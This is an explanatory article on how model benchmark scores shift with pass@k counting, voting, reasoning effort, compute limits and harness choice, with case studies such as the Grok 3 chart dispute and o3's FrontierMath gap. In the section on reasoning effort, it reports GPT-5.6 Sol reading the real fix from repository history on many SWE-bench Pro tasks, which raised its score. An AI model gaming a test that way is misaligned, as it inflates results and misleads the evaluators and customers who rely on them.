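The best temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also depends on *k*. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. With 100 attempts, more varied answers make it more likely that at least one is right. If a developer tunes each metric separately, its pass@1 and pass@100 scores come from different configurations.

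### The value of an answer key

The Codex results also show how much a pass@k score can depend on using the tests to pick out a correct program. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. Chen and colleagues also chose one of the 100 programs without running any tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word). This solved 44.5%. Without tests, a programmer would therefore have gained about 7 points from the extra attempts, compared with about 40 with a full set of tests.

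*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found a wider gap in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 128 competition-style problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But majority voting and reward models (second models trained to score answers) often failed to select a correct answer, and the largest gain from either method over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

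On SWE-bench Lite, the easier subset of the software-repair benchmark, Brown and colleagues raised an open DeepSeek model's score from 15.9% with one attempt per problem to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. The tests used to identify successful repairs included some written for the real fix. A programmer with an open bug report doesn't have those tests yet, so the result doesn't show that a DeepSeek user could have beaten the record.

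Some users do have a good way to check answers. If a mathematician asks for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, the software will reject the failures. Programmers can catch some failures but not all. Verdent, which sells a coding agent, argues in *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) that pass@3 is close to how developers work, since they try something, see it fail and try again. It reports that its agent scores 76.1% on pass@1 and 81.2% on pass@3 across all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The argument is fair for failures that a developer notices, but it doesn't cover a repair that looks finished and has broken something else.

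For a user who can check answers, several attempts with a cheap model may also be better value than one with an expensive model. In the same study of SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks for a total of $10.80. A single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

Pass@k is nearly meaningless on multiple-choice tests. With four options, blind guessing gets at least one of ten attempts right 94% of the time.

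### Reliability

For a customer-service system, consistent success matters more than the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at a task. In the benchmark, one language model plays a shop or airline customer, and the model under test has to handle the request by looking up and changing database records while following the company's rules. The grader checks that the final database matches the correct one and that the customer got the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

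If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. Its actual rate was much higher, at 25%, which means that it could do some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. A shop could perhaps give the model the first kind and keep the second for its staff, but it could not tell from pass@1 alone that the tasks differ in this way.

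The unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all correct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this formula and the one for pass@k both require earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the model cancels an order on its first attempt, the evaluator has to restore the order before the second.

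Pass@k and pass^k are most informative together. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, reports both for GLM-5.3-Flash on one group of 48 tasks. The model solved 26 tasks at least once in three attempts (a pass@3 of 54.2%) and 15 every time (a pass^3 of 31.2%), so on 11 tasks the result varied between attempts. It never solved any of a second group of 18 tasks, so allowing three attempts did not raise its score there.

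### The Grok 3 dispute

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched its model Grok 3 in a live stream, showing bar charts with parts of some bars shaded lighter. The next day, Interconnects asked in *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* what the shaded parts showed, and noted that nobody outside xAI could tell how much computation was behind each bar. LatestLY (2025) quotes a user who guessed on 18 February that the shaded parts were best-of-n scores and argued that, if so, Grok 3 was really on the level of o1, an older OpenAI model.

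xAI's written announcement followed on 19 February. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The competition has 30 questions, so 93.3% corresponds to 28 correct answers, each chosen by a vote among 64 attempts. The questions were only a week old, which makes it unlikely that Grok 3 had seen them in training.

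xAI also published single-attempt scores. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* lists them beside the score that the independent evaluation site MathArena had measured for o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting:

| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in xAI's chart |

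OpenAI's model scored higher than both Grok models on single attempts, but the chart showed both Grok models ahead because their bars included the gain from voting and the bar for OpenAI's model did not. Inside Telecom's *xAI’s Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's side objected to this omission. The chart doesn't show which model would have scored highest if all three had used voting.

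According to LatestLY, Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, wrote on 20 February that the Grok team's incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" were disappointing and that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used."

Power's claim about every evaluation seems too strong. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, interprets xAI's results as showing that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on an older edition of the AIME, on the science questions of GPQA and on a coding benchmark. It attributes the higher scores to an "unspecified" amount of extra computation, so evidently not every reader noticed the cons@64 label.

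Babuschkin's reply was partly right. OpenAI had published charts with cons@64 scores, but Data Phoenix points out that it used them differently. OpenAI showed the cons@64 score of its older model, o1, to demonstrate that o3-mini-high could beat it with a single attempt. This put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage, whereas xAI's comparison favored its own model. A better precedent for xAI is the chart from OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3, which showed a score of 25% on FrontierMath, with a dark bar reaching about 7% and an unexplained light bar above it. The forum post *o3* took the dark bar to be the single-attempt score and the one most comparable with earlier records. If that is correct, OpenAI had also promoted its own model with a multi-attempt score, and had explained it less clearly than xAI later did.

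Despite both precedents, a reader of the Grok chart who took 93.3% as the result of asking Grok 3 each question once would have overestimated its score by 16 points. At launch, xAI told subscribers to press a "Think" button for reasoning and said that programmers would get access in the coming weeks, so a subscriber who wanted the vote would have had to ask each question 64 times and count the answers. A "Big Brain" mode reportedly used additional computation, but there was no evidence that it included such a vote.

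On single attempts, o3-mini-high led Grok 3 by 9.3 points, or about three questions. The standard error of the difference is roughly 10 points if we treat the two scores as independent, so the lead was weak evidence about which model was better.

One user quoted by LatestLY thought that Grok looked good and that OpenAI's single-attempt score deserved more scrutiny, because the "high" setting also uses extra computation to raise accuracy. This is a serious objection to treating pass@1 as a neutral standard, since one long attempt can use more computation than several short ones.

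### Epoch AI's count of every success

In October 2025, Epoch AI published a study of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers. It used far more attempts than xAI had, but without misleading readers. The best score on a single run was 29%, and Epoch told readers to use that number if they wanted a model to solve such problems. Epoch also counted the problems that any model had ever solved on any run, a measure it called "pass@the-kitchen-sink". The total was 165 problems, or 57%.

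The count was meant to give some idea of where scores are heading, because if a model can solve a problem occasionally, later models will probably learn to solve it reliably. This only works if correct answers aren't lucky guesses. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

Epoch first ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times:

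| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

The second run raised GPT-5's total only to 35%, because the runs mostly solved the same problems. If every problem had been equally hard for GPT-5, the total would have reached 50%. Each doubling of the number of runs also added less than the one before. Brown and colleagues had found on other benchmarks that the share of solved problems often grows by a roughly constant amount each time the number of attempts is multiplied by the same factor. Under that pattern, GPT-5 would eventually solve nearly every problem, but Epoch saw no sign of this. When it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, all 1,000 attempts failed. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50% however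 many attempts it made.

The 57% came from combining these runs with 95 others, including 16 of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that nothing else solved, while the 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one. Of the 165 problems solved in total, 140 were solved in at least two of Epoch's six groups of runs, so models from different companies mostly solved the same problems. Epoch guessed that repeating all the runs indefinitely would still leave the total below 70%.

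That ceiling now looks doubtful as a measure of what the models can do, because Epoch's later audit found far more faulty problems than the estimate had allowed for. Some of the problems that no attempt solved probably had a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question, so more attempts could not have helped. The count of solved problems is less affected by these faults, since a model is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident.

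### How developers label parallel attempts

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two scores on its 489-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. The online guide *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* lists 63.7% for the standard setup and 70.3% for a high-compute setup that made parallel attempts and ranked them, a form of best-of-n. Anthropic put the results in a chart on its launch page, but the caption referred readers to an appendix for the method, so people could easily have copied the higher score without the explanation.

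Some press coverage kept such labels. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, another DeepLearning.AI article, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two rivals on GPQA Diamond. It reported 84.8% for Claude with parallel reasoning, 84.6% for Grok 3 with 64 votes and 79.7% for o3-mini at high effort. Readers could see that Claude and Grok 3 had used several attempts and that this might explain their lead over o3-mini.

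Later in 2025, Anthropic again reported two scores, this time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Verdent's table lists the 77.2% in the pass@1 column and the 82.0%, which used parallel computation, in the notes. The 82.0% is close to the 81.2% that Verdent reports for its own agent on pass@3, but it is more useful to a user who can't tell a good repair from a bad one, if the product includes Anthropic's selector.

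Agentpedia's copy of the June 2026 results for Claude Fable 5 labels the score of 61.7% on Toolathlon, a test of using many software tools, as pass@1, meaning the success rate for single attempts. It labels the 85.0% on a computer-use benchmark as pass@1 averaged over five runs. Unlike pass@k, such an average doesn't rise with the number of runs. On Terminal-Bench-Science, according to Vellum, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% on the public leaderboard, with three attempts per task, and 29.0% in Anthropic's own test, with about five times as many.

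Footnotes are still an unreliable place to find out how many attempts a score counts. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it stated in a footnote to its comparison table that rivals' scores were the best self-reported or publicly available ones, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026). Under that rule, a rival's score from parallel attempts could appear beside a Grok score from a single attempt. The rule favours the rivals, who had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks, but readers can't tell from it how many attempts were used for any of the scores.

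Labelling is harder when the parallel attempts take place inside the product. xAI describes Grok 4 Heavy, released in July 2025, as several independent agents that work on a task in parallel and then evaluate one another's results. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that the ordinary Grok 4 scored 25.4% on that exam, or 38.6% with tools, and that Heavy scored 44.4%. The only label on the higher score is the product's name. Heavy customers got the parallel attempts, so the score described their product fairly. Subscribers to cheaper plans could not expect the same score, because xAI sold Heavy only on its $300-a-month plan, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

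Outsiders also found Heavy hard to test, because xAI gave programmers no access to it at first. MathArena could only approximate it on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, explains that MathArena had the ordinary Grok 4 write 32 solutions to each problem and judge them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Human graders then scored the winner. This is best-of-n with the model choosing among its own solutions, and it had almost doubled scores on proofs in MathArena's earlier tests. Grok 4 still earned only 12% of the points, or 21% with a prompt xAI suggested.

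Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini raises the same difficulty because it also explores several lines of thought at once before it answers. In its FrontierMath study, Epoch AI counted Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as one run and recorded a score of 29%, the same as for a single run of GPT-5. Both scores are pass@1 because each system gave one answer per question, but the two systems could have used very different amounts of computation per answer.

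## Reasoning effort, compute budgets and agent software

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually gets more questions right when it writes more of them. Its accuracy on a benchmark therefore varies with test-time compute, and a headline score gives the accuracy at one level of compute.

ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports one model's scores at three reasoning-effort settings. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 46.0% at low effort, 56.0% at high and 61.4% at maximum. DeepSeek could truthfully announce any of these scores, and the highest is a third above the lowest. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, the same settings gave 84%, 87% and 89%. Raising the effort made less difference there because the model already solves most of the puzzles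 at low effort.

### The controls

| Control | What it sets | How it can lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | How much the model tends to reason and act | The model settles for a wrong answer too early |
| Token limit | How much text the model may read and write | The answer breaks off before the end |
| Time limit | How long an attempt may last | A slow model, or a slow server, runs out of time |
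| Tool-call limit | How many commands or moves the model may make | Long tasks end unfinished |
| Context handling | What the model still sees of a long conversation | The model forgets what it found and repeats work |
| Retries | Whether the evaluator reruns attempts that failed for technical reasons | Dropped connections count as wrong answers |
| Memory and processors | The size of the computer the model works on | Programs crash |

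Effort differs from the other six because it is a request to the model. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A model at low effort still thinks about a hard problem, but less than at a higher setting.

Epoch AI's published limits for SWE-bench Verified allow a model to use 2 million new tokens per task and reread another 20 million from stored conversation. The harness shows the model its remaining budget after every turn, and a model that goes over must submit its work as it stands. Models almost never reach these limits. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together and retested key models. Their scores rose significantly, so Epoch's default chart now leaves out the older results.

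Reasoning effort and token limits also interact. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, a 2026 study of question-and-answer games between models, tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. The model spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call and sometimes reached its 64,000-token limit before finishing the visible answer. The study therefore reports Gemini's results at medium effort, where it beat both rivals running at high effort. An evaluator who had kept Gemini at high effort and marked the cut-off answers wrong could easily have concluded that it was bad at the game.

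### When two curves cross

Suppose Model A scores 50% with 10,000 tokens per question and gains 3 points each time the budget doubles. Model B scores 38% with 10,000 tokens but gains 6 points per doubling.

| Tokens per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 38% |
| 40,000 | 56% | 50% |
| 160,000 | 62% | 62% |
| 640,000 | 68% | 74% |

Model A leads by 12 points at the smallest budget and trails by 6 at the largest. In general, if the models score *a*₁ and *a*₂ at a starting budget *C*₀ and gain *b*₁ and *b*₂ points per doubling, the curves meet at

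*C* = *C*₀ × 2^((*a*₁ − *a*₂)/(*b*₂ − *b*₁)),

which here is 10,000 × 2⁴, or 160,000 tokens. Real curves flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%, but they can still cross before that.

The comparison also depends on whether compute is measured in tokens or money. If Model B's tokens cost twice as much as Model A's, the same money buys half as many, which lowers B's score by 6 points at every level of spending. The curves then meet only at a budget that would buy 640,000 of Model A's tokens. Someone comparing the models at 320,000 tokens each would prefer B, while someone comparing them at equal cost might still prefer A.

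ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists Claude Opus 4.8's ARC-AGI-2 scores as 62.2% at low effort ($1.68 per task), 71.7% at medium ($2.39) and 72.1% at high ($2.74). Opus has no score at maximum effort because its connection kept timing out. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at maximum effort for $0.04 per task. Of these two models, only DeepSeek's is an option below $1.68 per task, and Opus is more accurate for anyone who can spend more. A chart of best scores would show Opus 11 points ahead but not that it cost roughly 70 times as much.

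### What extra effort does

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. They tested eight models on four benchmarks at the effort levels each model offers, with the same tasks, prompts and harness at every level.

More effort usually raised the score, but not always. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up, gaining five tasks and losing eight. With only one run per task, that difference could easily be luck, so the result doesn't show that the higher setting is worse, but it suggests that any benefit on this benchmark was small. When Sun and colleagues ran another coding benchmark four times, models lost tasks at higher effort about as often as chance would predict.

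The extra cost was much clearer. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the second-highest level. The model reasoned more at each step and took an average of 28.4 steps instead of 14.7, and each step adds the cost of rereading the conversation so far. In the most extreme case across all models and benchmarks, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. Switching reasoning off can also raise the cost. Without reasoning, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna took about four times as many steps as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

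Higher effort also changed how the models worked. In SWE-bench Pro's original test environment, where the project's recorded history can reveal the real fix, GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the second-highest effort level. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at that higher level fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the original gain from higher effort therefore probably came from looking up the answer more often. Buyers whose bugs have no published fix would probably benefit less from higher effort.

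On some tasks, reasoning effort barely changes strong models' scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models can tell which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. GPT-5.5 improved from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at the highest, and Grok 4.3 scored 0.2 points lower at high effort than at low. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano improved from 77.0% to 84.3%. The top three models ranked in the same order whether compared at each model's best level or at the highest level all three offered.

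### The size of the computer

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the test machines. The benchmark lists a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system enforced this amount as a strict limit and shut down a container, the isolated environment in which a model works, as soon as it exceeded its memory limit. The leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

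Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource configurations, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% across that range, and the score rose by 6 points. Chance alone would produce a score difference that large less than 1% of the time.

Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score was within noise because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. When the limit was removed entirely, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4 points. The additional memory made new approaches possible, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

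Memory limits can favour one model over another. In a task about fitting a statistical model, some models first install the usual data-science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Running the task on a machine with ample memory removes that difference.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. On 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw the Terminal-Bench pattern in several of its own models but did not test others rigorously. It advises treating leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks with scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. That seems sensible, and many gaps in launch tables are smaller than 3 points.

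### Harness effects

Epoch AI reports that changing the harness shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These effects are far larger than noise, since the standard error of a difference between two scores is around 3 points with about 500 tasks. But they are maximum differences, and changing the harness changes the prompt, tools and sampling settings together, so the figures don't show which of these was responsible.

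Epoch thinks harnesses matter most for weaker models. Results collected in the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) fit this view. On the same benchmark, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while the stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The second range combines two models, so part of it may come from differences between the models rather than the harnesses.

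*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled experiment, found no such rule. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each. Before collecting data, he registered the design and his predictions, one of which was that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

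He compared three harnesses. In the plain one, a model alternates between thinking and acting until it has an answer. The second splits the work among a planner, an actor that carries out each part, and a rater that checks progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out in a fresh conversation.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model, scored 56% with the plain harness and 84% with the three roles. This 28-point gap was the largest in the study. On the easier questions, the gap for Opus was only 3 points.

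The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software bug. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the client software couldn't read, which ended the attempt. With the three-role harness, Opus failed to complete 18% of its attempts on the harder questions, almost always for this reason. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, but it penalizes the harness for a bug it didn't cause. Excluding them could overstate the gap if the bug occurred more often on difficult questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

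Even that isn't purely an effect of how the harness organises the work, because the tools differed too. The plain harness gave the models a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace left reasoning off for every model to save money, and a model that already plans in its own reasoning might gain less from a harness that makes it plan.

The study is still good evidence that there is no standard correction for harnesses. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Gemini beat Opus by 13 points with the plain harness, but by 2 when each model used its best harness and the attempts affected by the bug were excluded.

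### Context handling on ARC-AGI-3

A single part of the harness can have an even larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and it scores models by comparing the number of actions they need with the number humans need. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, OpenAI examined the official harness and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

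OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens, when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI also does this in ChatGPT. The public games are easier than those behind the 7.8%.

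ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses the context handling that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Developer's context handling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
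| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Effort level changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, but hardly matters with the developer's context handling. A higher setting does not always use more computation, and Astra's cheapest run in each column was at maximum effort. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high without reasoning as at low effort.

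These results also help explain the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% that the press reported when Astra came out. The 7.8% came from the official harness. Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, about 55 points higher, and the remaining 37 points came with the special context handling.

Which column to use depends on the question. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which is useful for comparing them. A programmer who builds on Astra will probably use OpenAI's context handling, so the higher score is closer to what they would get. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. He thinks comparisons may be unequal when companies use different settings, but finds this acceptable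 "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now labels and publishes both kinds of result.

### Where settings matter little

Scores on science questions with a single answer are much less sensitive to the program used to run them. Public programs for running GPQA Diamond word their instructions differently and use default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss with such differences, the average score ranged only from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise. A test of 198 questions could miss an effect of a few points, but it would probably have shown one as large as those on SWE-bench Verified.

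Harnesses also matter less when the models differ widely in ability. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B with two kinds of harness in eight scientific environments. The choice of model explained more of the variation than the harness did, and the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. But GPT-4o was an old model by then, and a harness would need to have a very large effect to raise its score above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Leading models are often only a few points apart, so a much smaller effect can change their order.

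### Why "high" means different things

Each company decides how many effort levels its models have and what each level does. For GPT-6 Astra, "high" is two steps below the maximum. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it is the highest of three levels. Docker, whose agent software connects to models from several companies, notes that older OpenAI models such as o3-mini accept only low, medium and high, so the "high" in o3-mini-high was the top setting.

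Most Claude models default to high effort, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. A customer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level therefore gets a lower setting. Anthropic also warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and advises customers to test the levels again.

Running two models at the same effort label doesn't mean they use the same amount of computation. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.8 at low effort and DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort scored within a point of each other, but the Opus run cost about 40 times as much. Token counts are a better basis for comparison, though tokens from different models differ in price and in the computation needed to produce them. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models let programmers set a number of thinking tokens, but the model could still use more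 or fewer.

### What an undisclosed budget hides

A developer might announce a score of 62% without giving the budget. Both invented models above score 62% at 160,000 tokens. Doubling the budget would add 3 points to one model's score and 6 to the other's, while cutting it to a quarter would lower their scores to 56% and 50% respectively. Without more information, a reader can't tell which kind of model this is, how much compute the score required, or whether a rival would score higher with the same budget. The reader also can't tell how many failures came from a token or time limit and how many would have happened with any budget.

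OpenAI's Astra launch table reported "the maximum at any effort", a rule that doesn't identify which effort level produced the score. On ARC-AGI-3 with the developer's context handling, ARC Prize got its best result at high effort, so a customer who assumed that the best score required the maximum setting would have chosen a lower-scoring one. The difference was only 1.3 points and may have been luck.

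Outsiders can reconstruct the curve of score against compute by running the model themselves, but this is expensive for long tasks. The twelve ARC-AGI-3 runs of Astra cost about $359,000. The developer could save them much of that expense by publishing two or more points with their costs. Two points are enough to estimate roughly how much additional compute helps over that range, but not where the curve flattens. For OpenAI's o3 in 2024, ARC Prize published scores at two compute levels but a dollar cost only for the cheaper one.

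## When the tested model is not the released model

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, said that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a republished TechCrunch report. Most rival models solved about 2%. OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own score of about 10% for the released model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

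The difference between the two scores is too large to be due to chance. If OpenAI's score covered 180 problems and Epoch's covered 290, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, and the observed difference is four times that.

### Four explanations for o3's FrontierMath score

Epoch suggested three possible reasons: OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute, or an early set of 180 problems instead of the 290 in Epoch's test. Statements from OpenAI and ARC Prize added a fourth, that the model itself had changed.

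| Possible cause | Status |
|---|---|
| A different model | OpenAI confirmed it |
| More test-time compute | OpenAI confirmed it, but gave no amount for FrontierMath |
| A more powerful harness | Unconfirmed |
| 180 problems instead of 290 | Unconfirmed, and probably too small to explain the whole gap |

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and real-world use, so its results might differ from those of the December version. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Zhou as saying that the changes made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that customers could not get as much compute as the December version had used. Neither statement shows how many of the 15 points came from the model and how many from the compute.

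Arithmetic limits how much the choice of problems can explain. The released o3 scored 10% on 290 problems, so it solved about 29. Even if all 29 were in the early set of 180, its score on that set would have been only 16%. This assumes that the later set contains all of the earlier one, which may not be quite true, because Epoch had removed ten problems to publish as examples. If all ten came from the early set and o3 would have solved every one, its score would rise to 39/180, or 22%, still below 25%.

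BusinessGhana notes that the lower score in OpenAI's December chart, the dark bar at about 7%, matches what Epoch later found. A reader who relied on that score would have had a roughly accurate idea of the product. But OpenAI quoted the higher figure on its live stream, and most readers remembered it.

### The same gap for o3-mini

OpenAI's FrontierMath score for its smaller model o3-mini was 21 points higher than Epoch's. OpenAI wrote on its launch page in early 2025 that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, which lets the model run short programs. It called the number provisional and said the chart on the same page showed results without tools. Epoch's own test, also at high effort, gave 11%.

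The Python tool is probably not the whole reason, since Epoch AI also lets models run Python. A large difference in compute is more plausible. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had the written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run and described it as extremely long, with the model disputing its own steps, correcting errors and backtracking until it found a solution it was confident in. Epoch's limit at the time was roughly 100,000 tokens per problem, a tenth of what it allows now. Glazer made these remarks in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post by an employee of the European AI Office. He added that he was "pretty sure" the public had no way to get such performance from o3-mini.

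The results also differed by difficulty. OpenAI's score on the hardest tier was over 28%, close to its overall score. When Epoch tested o3-mini at medium effort, the model did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Longer reasoning may help most on hard problems, or the two organisations may have used different problems. Epoch said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

If OpenAI tested the same o3-mini that it sold, then settings alone produced a larger gap for o3-mini than the one for o3, and they could explain o3's gap without the change of model. But it is uncertain whether OpenAI tested that version, because a commenter on the forum post suspected that it had used its best internal one.

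The higher scores also misled specialists. When Glazer heard about the 25%, he expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The post's writer, a silver medalist there, later tried o3-mini in the ordinary chat interface and found it worse at competition problems than he had been in ninth grade. He attributed most of this mismatch to the benchmark, because FrontierMath problems require a number or formula while olympiad problems require proofs. After reading Glazer's comment, he gave more weight to the difference in compute.

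### The same model on ARC-AGI

OpenAI also announced o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, in December 2024. ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, ran this test itself, at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks with 6 samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task, which took about 172 times as much compute.

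Using the price of o3-pro, a later OpenAI model, ARC Prize now estimates that the smaller run cost $26 per task and the larger one $4,560. Compute doubled about seven and a half times between the two runs, and each doubling added 1.6 points on average. The larger run solved about 12 more tasks for an additional $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per extra task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the same kind of puzzle.

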